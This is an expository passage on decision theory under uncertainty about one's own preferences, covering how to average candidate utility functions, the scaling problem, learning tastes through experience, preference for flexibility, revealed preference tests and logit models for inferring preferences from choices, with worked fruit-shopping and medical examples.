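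The planner can still average the utilities of whole histories, as he would for a single choice. But he can't put one constant discount factor into the MDP and expect the right answer at every delay. The right factor is 0.9 for a reward one step away, but about 0.95 per step for a reward twenty steps away. He needs the average of every power of the discount factor, not just of the factor itself. Houlding shows that these calculations have exact solutions for a class of polynomial utility functions if beliefs follow normal distributions. This makes them easier, but a normal distribution always gives some probability to discount factors above 1 or below 0.

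The same mistake is possible with caution about risk. In one of Houlding's examples, rewards run from 0 to 100 and the candidate utility functions are

u(r | θ) = [log(r + θ) − log θ] / [log(100 + θ) − log θ]

where θ is 10, 20 or 30, and a lower θ means more caution. Suppose the three are equally likely. A reward of 50 then has utilities of 0.747, 0.699 and 0.669, with an average of 0.705. Someone who can have 50 for certain, or a 70% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, should take the 50, because the gamble is worth 0.70. But if her adviser averages θ instead and uses the candidate with θ = 20, he will value the 50 at 0.699 and recommend the gamble.

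### The scale problem

Even when all these conditions hold, the averages depend on how the modeller has scaled the candidates. Multiplying a utility function by 2 doesn't change the preferences it represents. If the modeller doubles the utility function for the case in which the shopper loves bananas, it gives the banana 1.8 and the apple 1.3, and she still prefers the banana by the same standard-gamble measurements. The other candidate still gives them 0.3 and 0.65. But the averages are now

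banana: 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05

apple: 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.975

and she should buy the banana. Nothing about her tastes or her beliefs has changed.

Doubling one candidate has the same effect on her choice as raising its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. With the original numbers, she gains 0.25 by choosing the banana if she loves it and loses 0.35 if she doesn't, so she should buy the apple unless the modeller multiplies the first candidate by more than 1.4. To justify a scaling, he has to know whether missing a banana she would have loved is worse for her than eating one she doesn't like.

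Adding a constant to a candidate utility function doesn't change the choice, because it changes every option's average utility by the same amount. So for a choice between options like these, the candidates need a common unit but not a common zero. Candidates on a common scale are called commensurable utilities.

One way to treat the candidates equally is to give the best fruit a 1 and the worst fruit a 0 under each. The banana then scores 1 if she loves it and 0 if she doesn't, and the apple scores the reverse. Both average 0.5, so they tie, whereas the apple came out ahead with the original numbers and the banana with the doubled ones. These scores reflect only how likely she is to prefer each fruit, not by how much.

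*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier 2002), which is about software that asks people about their preferences, acknowledges in a footnote that averaging requires "calibration assumptions", and says that worried readers can think of utility as expected monetary value. Money does provide a unit, and the painting's buyer could average $100 and $60 because both were amounts she would pay. But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever candidate is right, which would be doubtful if, for instance, one candidate described someone who hardly cares about money.

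### A shared best and worst outcome

Boutilier returned to the problem in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003), which studied when averaging over utility functions makes sense, given the usual axioms. "Expected expected utility" is the value in the proofs above, with one expectation over what will happen and another over which utility function is right.

According to Houlding, Boutilier's solution is a condition called extremum equivalence. Every candidate must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and the modeller must give each of these two outcomes the same utility under every candidate. The shopper's original numbers meet this condition if, whether or not she likes bananas, her favourite meal is the best possible lunch and going without lunch is the worst outcome. The doubled numbers don't, because they make her favourite meal worth 2 under one candidate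 and 1 under the other.

With this condition, the modeller can treat the choice of a fruit as a two-stage gamble. A lottery picks the utility function, and then a standard gamble gives her either the best or the worst outcome. Since these two outcomes are the same whichever function the lottery picks, he can combine the chances and treat the banana as a 0.6 chance of the best outcome.

Many researchers scale utilities this way anyway. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) describe it as customary to set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. This is harmless for one known utility function, because any other scale would give the same choices. But a modeller who averages several candidates scaled this way assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under all of them. Suppose one candidate describes a food lover and the other describes someone who barely notices what she eats. Both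 might rank a favourite meal first and no lunch last, but it is hard to believe that a good lunch matters equally to both.

Houlding also objects that candidates often disagree about which outcomes are best and worst. If the only outcomes are an apple and a banana, and two candidates rank them differently, the best outcome under one is the worst under the other, so the condition fails.

### Comparing states of mind

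Houlding's own method works even when the candidates have different best and worst outcomes. He calls each candidate a state of mind and treats it as part of the outcome, so an outcome might be "a banana, for someone who loves bananas". The person picks the best and the worst of all these combinations, which get utilities of 1 and 0. For each candidate, she then compares its best outcome, and separately its worst, with a gamble between the overall best and the overall worst. Her two answers fix that candidate's scale.

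One of his examples is a patient choosing between treatments. Each treatment has a score for recovery time, t, and a score for side effects, s, both from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. She may care only about recovering quickly, in which case her utility is t, or she may care equally about both, in which case it is a rescaled version of 0.5t + 0.5s. She judges that perfect scores would be best, and zero scores worst, if she cares only about speed. For the other state of mind, she values perfect scores at 0.7 and zero scores at 0.2. Its utility function is therefore

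0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5t + 0.5s)

(The thesis gives the two constants as 0.3 and 0.4, which don't fit her answers.)

Both candidates agree on the best and worst scores here, so Boutilier's condition would give both the full range from 0 to 1. The choice of scale can change the decision. Suppose the two states of mind are equally likely, and she has to choose between a fast treatment with t = 0.7 and s = 0.1 and a gentle one with t = 0.5 and s = 0.9. On Boutilier's scale, the fast treatment averages (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 and the gentle one (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6. On Houlding's scale, the fast treatment still averages 0.55, but the gentle one falls to (0.5 + 0.55)/2 = 0.525. She should then choose the fast treatment, because treatment scores make less difference to her in the state of mind in which she prefers the gentle one.

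This flexibility requires difficult comparisons. To give the figure of 0.7, the patient has to compare getting perfect scores as someone who cares about both speed and side effects with a gamble that gives her perfect or zero scores as someone who cares only about speed. No doctor can offer her that gamble, because neither of them can choose her state of mind. Houlding accepts that this is difficult, but replies that the completeness axiom already requires people to make hypothetical choices. That is true, but an experimenter could at least offer most of the choices in the classical theory in principle.

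He also admits that someone who could compare every combination this way would already know her preferences and have little need for a theory of uncertain ones. His method requires only two comparisons per candidate, but it also requires the person to know the shape of each candidate's utility function. He suggests making the comparisons easier by describing the candidates in familiar terms, such as "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food".

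In the lunch example, familiar outcomes can be enough to set the unit. The shopper has eaten apples and has gone without lunch, and she has no reason to think that the difference between the two will matter more to her if she turns out to love bananas. If she holds the utilities of those two outcomes fixed across the candidate utility functions, the modeller can't double one candidate without doubling the other. The two outcomes don't have to be the best and the worst. This method works well when only one item is unfamiliar, but less well for someone deciding whether to become a parent, because parenthood may change how much she cares about almost everything else.

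### Whether choices can settle the scale

Economists call a very similar problem state-dependent utility. In Houlding's example, a gambler who is fond of the horse Red Rum may enjoy winning £100 on him more than winning £100 on another horse, Desert Orchid. If she prefers to bet on Red Rum, an observer can't tell whether she thinks he is more likely to win or just likes winning on him more. Houlding notes that, in a one-off decision, uncertainty about one's own utility is a special case of state-dependent utility, where the state is one's unknown state of mind.

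For the shopper, let k be the number by which the modeller multiplies the candidate in which she loves bananas. She should buy the banana if

P(loves) × k × 0.25 > P(doesn't) × 0.35

Her choices depend only on the product of k and the odds that she loves bananas. Odds of 1 to 1 with k = 2 lead to the same choices as odds of 2 to 1 with k = 1. More evidence about her tastes doesn't separate the two cases, because if a friend's recommendation triples the odds, it triples the product in both.

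If the observer offers her a bet that pays $10 if she turns out to love bananas, her choice reveals the probability she assigns to loving them only if $10 is worth the same to her whether or not she loves them. That is another version of the assumption he is trying to test. The statistician Frank Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann used an axiom to exclude state-dependent utility from their version of expected utility theory. The axiom ensures that a person ranks prizes, and lotteries over prizes, the same way in every state, but not that a prize is equally valuable to her in every state.

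Economists have looked for evidence that would separate probability from value. Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs. If a gambler could train either horse, her choice might reveal which horse's victory she would value more. The shopper could do something similar only if she could change her tastes, for example by taking a course that teaches people to enjoy bananas. Houlding's theory rules this out because it treats her true preferences as fixed and beyond her control.

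Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind used preferences in hypothetical situations where the probabilities of the states are given. The observer might ask the shopper how sure she would have to be that she loves bananas before she bought one. If she says about 58%, k is 1, and if she says about 41%, k is 2. Her answer would determine the scale, but it is about an imaginary situation and is not an observed choice.

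If the shopper is choosing for herself, she can often ignore the problem. An observer can pick any convenient scale and adjust the probabilities to match her choices, and his predictions will still be right as she learns more. An adviser who gets the probabilities from somewhere else can't adjust them to make up for a badly chosen scale. Chajewska and colleagues, for example, propose estimating them from databases of other patients' utility functions. If half the patients in the records have utility functions like one candidate, that candidate gets a probability of one half.

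In a typical question, a patient chooses between living with a health condition and taking a drug that will either cure her or kill her painlessly. If an adviser gives the cure a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0 for every patient, he assumes that the difference between being cured and dying matters equally to all patients. Many people would consider this a fair way to treat patients, but the patients' choices could not show that the assumption is true.

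## People who are unsure of their own tastes

A shopper can find out whether she likes bananas by eating one. The economist Herbert Simon, quoted by Houlding, wrote that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". But a patient can't take a drug that may kill her and then decide whether the risk was worth it. The economist Cyert and the statistician DeGroot built their theory of adaptive utility, first published in 1975, on learning one's tastes from experience. In *Adaptive Utility* (1987), they complain that decision theorists usually let people revise their probabilities in light of new information, but not their utilities.

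### Trying things to find out

In Cyert and DeGroot's theory, a person's utility for an outcome depends on an unknown parameter θ, and she starts with a probability for each value that θ might have. Consuming something gives her evidence z, and she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | z) = P(z | θ)P(θ) / Σ_t P(z | t)P(t)

where t runs over all the possible values of θ. Her true tastes stay the same throughout, and only her beliefs about them change.

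Suppose the fruit shopper has to buy lunch on two days. An apple is worth 0.65 to her, a banana is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3, and eating one banana will tell her which. If she eats a banana on the first day, she can buy the better fruit on the second, which is worth 0.775 on average. If she doesn't, she will know no more on the second day than on the first. Her possible plans are worth

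banana, then the better fruit: 0.6 + 0.775 = 1.375

apple, then apple: 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30

apple, then banana: 0.65 + 0.6 = 1.25

She should start with the banana, even though she expects to enjoy it less than an apple. Doing so lowers her expected enjoyment by 0.05 on the first day and raises it by 0.125 on the second. If she waits until the second day to try the banana, she will have no lunches left in which to use what she learns.

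Trying a banana becomes more attractive as the number of lunches grows. If she doesn't like bananas, she loses 0.35 once. If she loves them, she gains 0.25 every day. With n days of lunches and a probability q of loving bananas, she should try one if

n × 0.25 × q > 0.35 × (1 − q)

For a single lunch, q has to be above 58%, but the threshold falls to 41% for two lunches and about 12% for ten. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe this kind of exploration as an investment whose return is information. They worked out the best plan for up to two decisions, and Houlding extended the solution to any number. The calculations soon become very large because a plan has to cover every combination of past choices, results and lessons.

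A shopper who buys a banana on Monday and an apple on Tuesday, at the same prices, may have learned on Monday that she doesn't like bananas. An economist who sees these purchases could mistake this for inconsistency or a change in her tastes. Her first purchase doesn't show that she expected to prefer the banana, either.

One banana may also be a poor guide, for example because it isn't ripe. Suppose it gives her the right impression 80% of the time. After a good impression, she will think she has an 80% chance of loving bananas, and another one will be worth 0.78 on average. After a bad impression, she will buy an apple. Starting with a banana is then worth

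0.6 + 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 1.315

which is only slightly better than two apples. If a banana gives the right impression only 70% of the time, the total falls to 1.285 and she should stick to apples.

Cyert and DeGroot also considered people who can't put a number on how much they enjoyed something, but can tell whether it was better or worse than they expected. Suppose the shopper thinks a banana's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, so she expects 0.6. If the banana is better than that, she will conclude that its utility is between 0.6 and 0.9, and expect 0.75 next time.

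### The Allais paradox and fads

Cyert and DeGroot thought that learning about one's own utility could also explain the Allais paradox, in which many people make two choices between lotteries that no single utility function fits. Houlding replies that this explanation works only if someone can learn about her preferences just by being offered the lotteries. The averaging result supports him, because until a person learns something, she chooses as if her utility function were the average of the candidates, which is itself a single utility function. Someone who answers two hypothetical questions in a row wins or loses nothing in between, so she could learn only from the questions themselves.

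He makes the same objection to their example of a homeowner who no longer wants to sell at her asking price once someone offers it. She may learn from the offer that the house would sell for more than she thought, but that is information about the market, not about her tastes.

Cyert and DeGroot also used their theory to explain fads, in which people switch to new products that are no better than the old ones. Houlding agrees that people may change their minds about a product after trying it, but thinks fads are more likely to come from real changes in taste. Learning can explain why someone buys a novelty once and never again, but it is less convincing when someone wears flared trousers for ten years, gives them up and later returns to them, since she already knew what wearing them was like.

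### Keeping options open

Sometimes a person can put off her choice until she knows what she wants, provided that she keeps her options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that a menu is never worse than a shorter menu it contains. He also assumed that if adding an item to a menu doesn't improve it, adding the same item to a longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either. Anyone who ranks menus this way acts as if she gave each menu x the value

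V(x) = Σ_s max U(b, s)

where the maximum is over the items b on the menu, and s runs over her possible future tastes. In other words, she finds the best item on the menu for each possible taste and adds up the results. The numbers U(b, s) already include any probabilities.

Suppose the shopper must decide today which fruits to pack for tomorrow, and will taste a slice of banana before she chooses what to eat. Packing only an apple is worth 0.65, packing only a banana is worth 0.6, and packing both is worth 0.775, because she can then eat whichever she likes better. If she knew her tastes, packing both would be no better than packing just her favourite. So if she prefers the pair to either fruit alone, an observer has evidence that she is unsure what she will want.

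Different sets of future tastes can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with three items, say an apple, a banana and a cherry. Someone always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Her choices could be explained by three possible future tastes, each with a different fruit as her favourite. The favourite has a utility of 2 and the other two fruits have a utility of 1 each. If we add up the utility of the best fruit on the menu under each taste, a single fruit is worth 4, any pair is worth 5, and all three are worth 6.

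But perhaps she will instead have a strict ranking of the fruits, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The possible rankings, from best to worst, are apple, cherry, banana; banana, apple, cherry; and cherry, banana, apple. If we add up the utility of the best available fruit under each ranking, a single fruit is now worth 3, a pair 5 and all three 6. Both explanations fit all her choices between menus.

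Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu offers an apple or a coin toss between a banana and a cherry, and the cook could add a coin toss between an apple and a banana. If the first explanation is right, the new item is useless to her, because one of the existing items will always be at least as good. If the second is right, she will want the new item when her ranking turns out to be banana, apple, cherry, because it will then be worth 1.5 and the existing items 1 each. An observer can therefore tell the two explanations apart by asking whether she would like the cook to add the new item.

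Dekel and colleagues proved that choices between menus of lotteries uniquely determine a finite set of possible future tastes, as long as each taste satisfies the expected-utility axioms. Their theory also covers people who sometimes want fewer options, such as someone who prefers a menu without a sweet snack because she expects it to tempt her.

### How likely is each taste?

Menu choices alone don't reveal how likely a person thinks each possible taste is, because they don't determine a common scale for the utilities of different tastes. A taste that is half as likely but has utilities twice as large adds the same amount to the value of every menu.

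Dekel and colleagues suggest separating the probability of a taste from its strength by using something the person values equally whatever her taste turns out to be, such as money. Suppose a shopper has packed an apple and can buy the right to swap it for a banana after tasting a slice. She has a 1/2 chance of loving bananas, in which case the swap would be worth $2 to her. She should pay up to $1 for the right to swap for free, and up to 50 cents for the right to swap at a price of $1. Someone with a 1/4 chance of gaining $4 would also pay up to $1 for the right to a free swap, but up to 75 cents for the right to a $1 swap. The amounts a shopper would pay for the two rights together reveal the probability, provided that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she loves bananas.

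In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) also look at what people later choose from the menu. If someone wants a restaurant that serves both steak and salad but orders steak every time, she was probably wrong to expect that she would want salad. In their model, adding an item improves a menu for her if and only if she sometimes chooses it, leaving aside ties. If she orders salad on 30% of evenings, the probability that she will want it is 30%, and her menu choices then show how much the menu matters to her on those evenings.

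Ahn and Sarver's method assumes that a person predicts her own choices correctly. If she orders salad on 30% of evenings but had expected to want it on 60%, someone using the method would wrongly conclude that she had expected 30%, and that the menu matters twice as much to her on those evenings as it does. The method is also better suited to moods that vary from evening to evening than to a lasting taste, such as one for bananas, which a person discovers only once.

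*Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) lets people's menu choices depend on observable events. For example, a forecast of cold weather may change how likely someone is to want soup, but not how much she enjoys it when she does. An observer can then separate the probabilities from the utilities by comparing the menus she chooses under different forecasts.

### Learning about detergent

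The best-known attempt to find this kind of learning in real purchases is Erdem and Keane's *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996), which used Nielsen scanner data on laundry detergent. According to Houlding, the data were daily records of about 3,000 households in two American test markets over three years. In the model, households don't know how good each brand is, and learn from using it and from seeing advertisements. A household's belief about a brand's quality is a normal distribution, and each use gives a noisy reading of that quality.

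Suppose a household expects a brand's quality to be 5, with a variance of 4, and each use gives a reading that also has a variance of 4. If the first reading is 9, the household gives it the same weight as its prior expectation and now expects 7. The variance of its belief falls to 2 after one use and to 1 after three. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) write in *Learning Models*, a survey of research in this area, that such households can start with the same beliefs and end up loyal to different brands because some happen to have better early experiences than others.

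Erdem and Keane found that this model fitted the purchases and predicted new ones better than formulas such as exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent purchases. They also compared a version in which households care only about the next purchase with one in which households plan ahead and may try a brand to learn about it. The second version fitted better by the usual statistical tests, but both led to similar estimates and marketing advice. The data therefore give good support to the idea that people learn from what they buy, but only modest support to the idea that they buy in order to learn.

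A household that plans ahead has a reason to try unfamiliar brands, but Erdem and Keane also found that households disliked uncertainty about quality, which discouraged them from trying them. A household may buy the same brand every month because it has learned that the brand is good, or because it doesn't stop to consider another. It is therefore hard to be sure how much brand loyalty comes from learning. Ching and colleagues say a key challenge is to separate learning from habit and from the effects of having detergent left at home.

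Houlding points out that these households are unsure about the brands, not necessarily about their own tastes. Someone may know exactly how much she values clean shirts without knowing whether a new detergent will remove a coffee stain. The same equations describe both kinds of uncertainty, so her purchases can't show which kind she has.

### Tastes that people never discover

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, asked which tastes a sensible person would never learn. They imagined Alice, who has stable tastes but has to try each good to find out how much she likes it. Her income and lifetime are limited, and a tiny amount of a good teaches her nothing, so trying something new means giving up something else she could have bought. She is less likely to learn her taste for a good if she is poor, impatient or averse to risk, or if the good is expensive, rare or unappealing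 at first sight.

Alice also tends to become too pessimistic. Suppose ten unfamiliar fruits are all worth 0.7 to her, but she guesses 0.8 for five of them and 0.6 for the others. Her guesses are right on average. If apples are worth 0.65 and she trusts her guesses enough not to experiment, she will try only the first five fruits and discover that they are worth 0.7. She will go on believing the other five are worth 0.6 and never find out that she would prefer them to apples. Her choices will look stable, although half of her beliefs about these fruits are still wrong.

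Delaney and colleagues tested the theory in an online experiment with fictitious goods. They assigned each participant a hidden value for every good and showed them only a starting guess, which was the true value plus or minus a random error. In each round, participants had a budget to spend on the available goods, which always included one with a known value. Once they bought a unit of a good, the software showed them its true value from then on. Their purchases determined how much real money they earned. The researchers ran eight versions of the experiment, varying the budget, the number of rounds and the size of the errors.

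Participants did buy goods to learn about them, but made more mistakes than the theory predicts. They were less likely to learn the value of a good if it appeared rarely, their starting guess was low, or their budget was small. There was also some evidence that they learned less with fewer rounds. Their losses from poor choices shrank over time but didn't disappear, and their remaining errors were mostly pessimistic.

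Because the researchers assigned every participant's true values, they can measure these errors precisely but can't show whether people have true values for real goods. Participants also learned each value from a screen, which is easier than working out how much they like a food such as celeriac.

### Are preferences discovered or constructed?

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people may not know their tastes at first, but discover them through experience. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, among others, think that people often have no settled preference to discover, and construct one when asked. In an experiment supporting this view, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked people whether they would buy products at a price based on the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits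 generally named higher amounts, although the digits had nothing to do with the products.

Researchers can measure how imprecise someone's stated preferences are by asking about the same thing in different ways. Suppose a woman would pay at most $3 for a mug, but if she owned it, would want at least $6 to give it up. If she had one precise value for it, the two answers should be nearly the same. She may have no exact value between $3 and $6, in which case her preferences could be incomplete. But the gap could also arise because she dislikes losing things, or is used to starting with a low offer when she buys and a high one when she sells, so it isn't a pure measure of imprecision.

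Preference reversals are another sign of imprecision. Someone chooses a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but puts a higher price on the second gamble. Which gamble she seems to prefer depends on whether she is choosing or naming a price.

Plott's view predicts that such inconsistencies should shrink with practice, and they often do. In their review of earlier experiments, Delaney and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices tends to fall when people choose repeatedly and see the results. They also describe a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, in which repeating the choices made people more consistent only when they received feedback. This also supports Houlding's objection to Cyert and DeGroot, because facing the choices again wasn't enough by itself.

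But consistency after practice doesn't show that people have discovered a taste they already had. They may have constructed an answer the first time and then remembered it, or learned how the experiment works. In some of these experiments the researchers assigned the values, as Delaney and colleagues did. The evidence on stability outside the laboratory is mixed. Delaney and colleagues cite studies that found fairly stable preferences over long periods, but also a 2015 study by Chuang and Schechter in developing countries. That study found that each person's preferences had very little stability over several years, except in surveys about social preferences.

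A better test would suggest different prices for an unfamiliar food to two similar groups, then have everyone keep eating it in equal amounts, because people who choose for themselves may give up too early, as Alice does. The two groups' valuations should move towards each other if people are discovering their tastes, but the effect of the first price could last for years if they are constructing them.

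The evidence counts against the assumption that people always know their own tastes, but Plott's view is a reasonable approximation for things they buy often. Someone who has eaten a hundred bananas probably knows how much she likes them. Neither side has much evidence about choices that people make only once or twice, such as whether to have a risky operation, because nobody gets enough practice for their preferences to settle. A doctor who asks a patient how much she would mind the side effects may be finding out something she already partly knew, or may be helping her make up her mind. In the second case, the way he asks could affect which treatment she chooses.

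## Inferring preferences from choices

An observer who worries that his questions will influence a person's answers can look at her past choices instead. How much he learns depends on what he assumes about her. If he assumes only that she chooses consistently and prefers more to less, he can work out how she ranks some options but not others. If he also assumes something about how often she makes mistakes, he can put a probability on each candidate utility function.

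### What receipts can settle

Samuelson's condition rules out a reversal between two bundles of goods. Economists now use a stronger condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which also covers chains of bundles. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, call a purchased bundle revealed preferred to any bundle that would have cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred to any that would have cost less. GARP forbids cycles, so if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, B must not be strictly revealed preferred to A.

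Anyone who maximises a utility function that increases with quantity satisfies GARP, because a cycle would require a bundle to have higher utility than itself. Afriat (1964) proved the more surprising converse, that any list of purchases satisfying GARP fits some increasing utility function, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (published in a journal in 1967). Without the assumption that more is better, the theorem would be trivial, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything.

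Suppose apples and bananas both cost $1 a kilo in the first week, and a household spends $10 on five kilos of each. In the second week apples cost 50 cents and bananas $2, and the household spends $6 on eight kilos of apples and one of bananas. The second bundle would have cost $9 in the first week, so the household prefers the first bundle. The first bundle would have cost $12.50 in the second week, more than the household spent, so the second choice doesn't contradict this preference and GARP holds.

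The observer can also compare bundles that the household never chose between. In the first week, twelve kilos of apples would have cost more than the household spent. In the second week they would have cost $6, so the household likes the second bundle at least as much as twelve kilos of apples. It must therefore prefer five kilos of each fruit to the twelve kilos.

To build a utility function, Afriat's method gives the bundle xᵗ from each week t a utility uᵗ, and gives each week a positive number λᵗ for the value of an extra dollar. With pᵗ for that week's prices, these numbers must satisfy

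uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

for every pair of weeks s and t. If λ is 1 in both weeks and the second bundle has utility 0, the first bundle's utility, u, can be anything from 1 to 6.5. For each of these values, the function

U(a, b) = min{u + (a + b − 10), 0.5a + 2b − 6}

fits both receipts, where a and b are kilos of apples and bananas. Nothing the household could have bought for $10 in the first week scores more than u, and nothing it could have bought for $6 in the second scores more than 0.

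A bundle of ten kilos of apples and two of bananas has a utility of 3 whether u is 1 or 6. The household would prefer it to five kilos of each fruit if u is 1 but not if u is 6, so we can't tell from the receipts which bundle it prefers. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that a chain of revealed preferences leads from one purchased bundle to another exactly when every suitable utility function that fits the purchases ranks the first at least as high as the second. Following these chains therefore finds every ranking of purchased bundles that can be inferred from the purchases.

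The observer can use the same reasoning to predict purchases. Suppose that in the third week apples cost $1, bananas cost $2, and the household has $15 to spend. It can just afford five kilos of each fruit again. If it bought six kilos of bananas and three of apples instead, it would be choosing a bundle that it turned down in the first week, when that bundle cost only $9. The observer can therefore predict that the household will buy no more than five kilos of bananas, although it could afford seven and a half. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that such bounds can be very wide when there are few purchases, but narrow as purchases at different prices accumulate.

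Real receipts often contain contradictions. In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to measure how serious they are. The shopper who switched between coffee and cake spent $9 each week, although the bundle she bought in the other week would have cost $6. If the observer counts a bundle as turned down only when it cost less than two thirds of what she spent, the contradiction disappears. She acts like someone who may waste up to a third of her money. The observer can measure her inconsistency this way, but can't tell which purchase was the mistake.

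### Choices between risks

Receipts show how a person ranks her options, but an adviser who faces uncertain outcomes also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. He can learn this from her choices between risks. For example, by watching whether a walker takes her umbrella on days with different forecasts, he could narrow down the chance of rain at which she is indifferent between taking it and leaving it.

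*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) works out how many decisions made under uncertainty an observer needs to see to infer someone's preferences. Its main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Her losses are scaled so that treating someone who isn't having one has a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and no treatment has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so she should treat the patient whenever q is at least c. If she treats a patient with an 11% chance of a heart attack but not one with a 9% chance, then c is between 0.09 and 0.11, and she considers a missed heart attack about eight to ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

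To estimate c to within ε, the observer needs a number of decisions proportional to

1/(p_c ε)

where p_c measures how common patients near the doctor's threshold are. Halving the error takes twice as many patients. If every diagnosis were obvious, p_c would be zero. Doctors with very different values of c would then make identical decisions, and the observer couldn't tell them apart. One might expect uncertainty to make a person's preferences harder to infer, but here it is what makes inference possible.

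The observer has to know the probabilities the doctor used. If she overestimates everyone's risk, he may conclude that she is especially afraid of missing a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell also considered doctors who ignore part of the evidence, such as one test result. They showed that an observer can still recover c if he knows which evidence the doctor ignores, and under further conditions even if he doesn't.

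### Allowing for mistakes

A busy doctor will sometimes treat a patient at 8% and send one home at 12%. In the noisy-choice model, she has a utility uᵢ for each option i, but acts on uᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error. The error may be a slip or a passing mood, or it may stand for something that matters to her but that the observer can't see. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the type I extreme value distribution, the probability that she chooses option i is

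P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)

This is the logit formula, which the statistician Germán Rodríguez derives in his lecture notes for β = 1. The rationality parameter β measures how closely choices follow utility. If β is 0, all options are equally likely, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best one. Between two options, the odds of choosing the first are exp(β × the difference in utility), so she is more likely to make small mistakes than large ones. Only the product of β and the utilities appears in the formula, so the observer has to fix the scale of one of them.

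The economist Daniel McFadden turned this model into a practical forecasting tool. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972, published in final form in 1974) drew on work by the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. He was interested in travel, where people with different tastes face the same choice between a car and a bus. Some of the randomness in his model comes from differences between travellers, so a low β needn't mean any of them is careless.

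Suppose β is 1 and a traveller's utility falls by 0.04 for each minute of a trip and by 0.4 for each dollar. A 40-minute train ride for $2 has a utility of −2.4, and a 30-minute drive for $5 has a utility of −3.2, so she takes the train with probability 69%. These weights imply that she would pay $1 to save ten minutes. A researcher who doesn't know the weights can estimate them by finding the values that make the choices in a sample of real trips most probable. He can then forecast demand for a new kind of transport by adding it to the formula.

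McFadden tested this on the BART railway in the San Francisco area before it opened. As he recalled in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. His team surveyed individual travellers and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But he admitted that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Errors in different directions can cancel out, so an accurate total doesn't show that the estimated preferences are accurate.

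The error about buses may reflect a known weakness of the logit formula. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company paints half its buses blue. If the researcher enters the blue bus as a third option, just as good as the others, the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. In reality, half would still drive, because the paint gives them no reason to switch. The formula goes wrong because it treats the errors for the two buses as independent, although anyone who likes red buses will like blue ones too. Later models allow the errors for similar options to be related.

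Crawford and De Rock object more broadly that a model with error terms can account for any set of choices. A few contradictory receipts are enough to violate GARP, but in the logit model they only lower the estimate of β. Economic theory also puts few restrictions on the shape of the errors, so a researcher's estimates may depend on an assumption chosen for convenience. However, the model does provide probabilities, which someone who has to act on a single observation will need.

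### Watching a colleague choose lunch

Suppose a helper buys lunch for a colleague. He knows an apple is worth 0.65 to her and thinks a banana is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3. A banana's expected value is 0.6, so he buys apples. Then he sees her take a banana from a bowl that also contains apples. Unlike the shopper who had never eaten a banana, she knows her own tastes, so she isn't experimenting.

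The helper assumes that β is 4. If bananas are worth 0.9 to her, the difference in utility is 0.25, and she would take the banana with probability

exp(4 × 0.25) / (1 + exp(4 × 0.25)) = 0.731

If they are worth 0.3, the difference is −0.35 and the probability is only 0.198. By Bayes' rule, the probability that bananas are worth 0.9 to her is now

0.5 × 0.731 / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.198) = 0.787

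or about 79%. The banana's expected value rises to 0.787 × 0.9 + 0.213 × 0.3, which is about 0.77, so he should now buy bananas.

His decision depends on β. If he thought she chose more carelessly, with a β of 1, the probability would rise only to 58%. The banana's expected value would be 0.646, so he should keep buying apples. With a β of 20, he would be almost certain that she loves bananas.

If she takes a banana again the next day, the probability rises to 93% with a β of 4. If she takes an apple instead, it falls to 55%, and he should go back to apples. Both calculations assume that her errors on the two days are independent. If she took bananas both times because the apples were at the bottom of the bowl, he learns very little from the second banana.

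### From single choices to sequences

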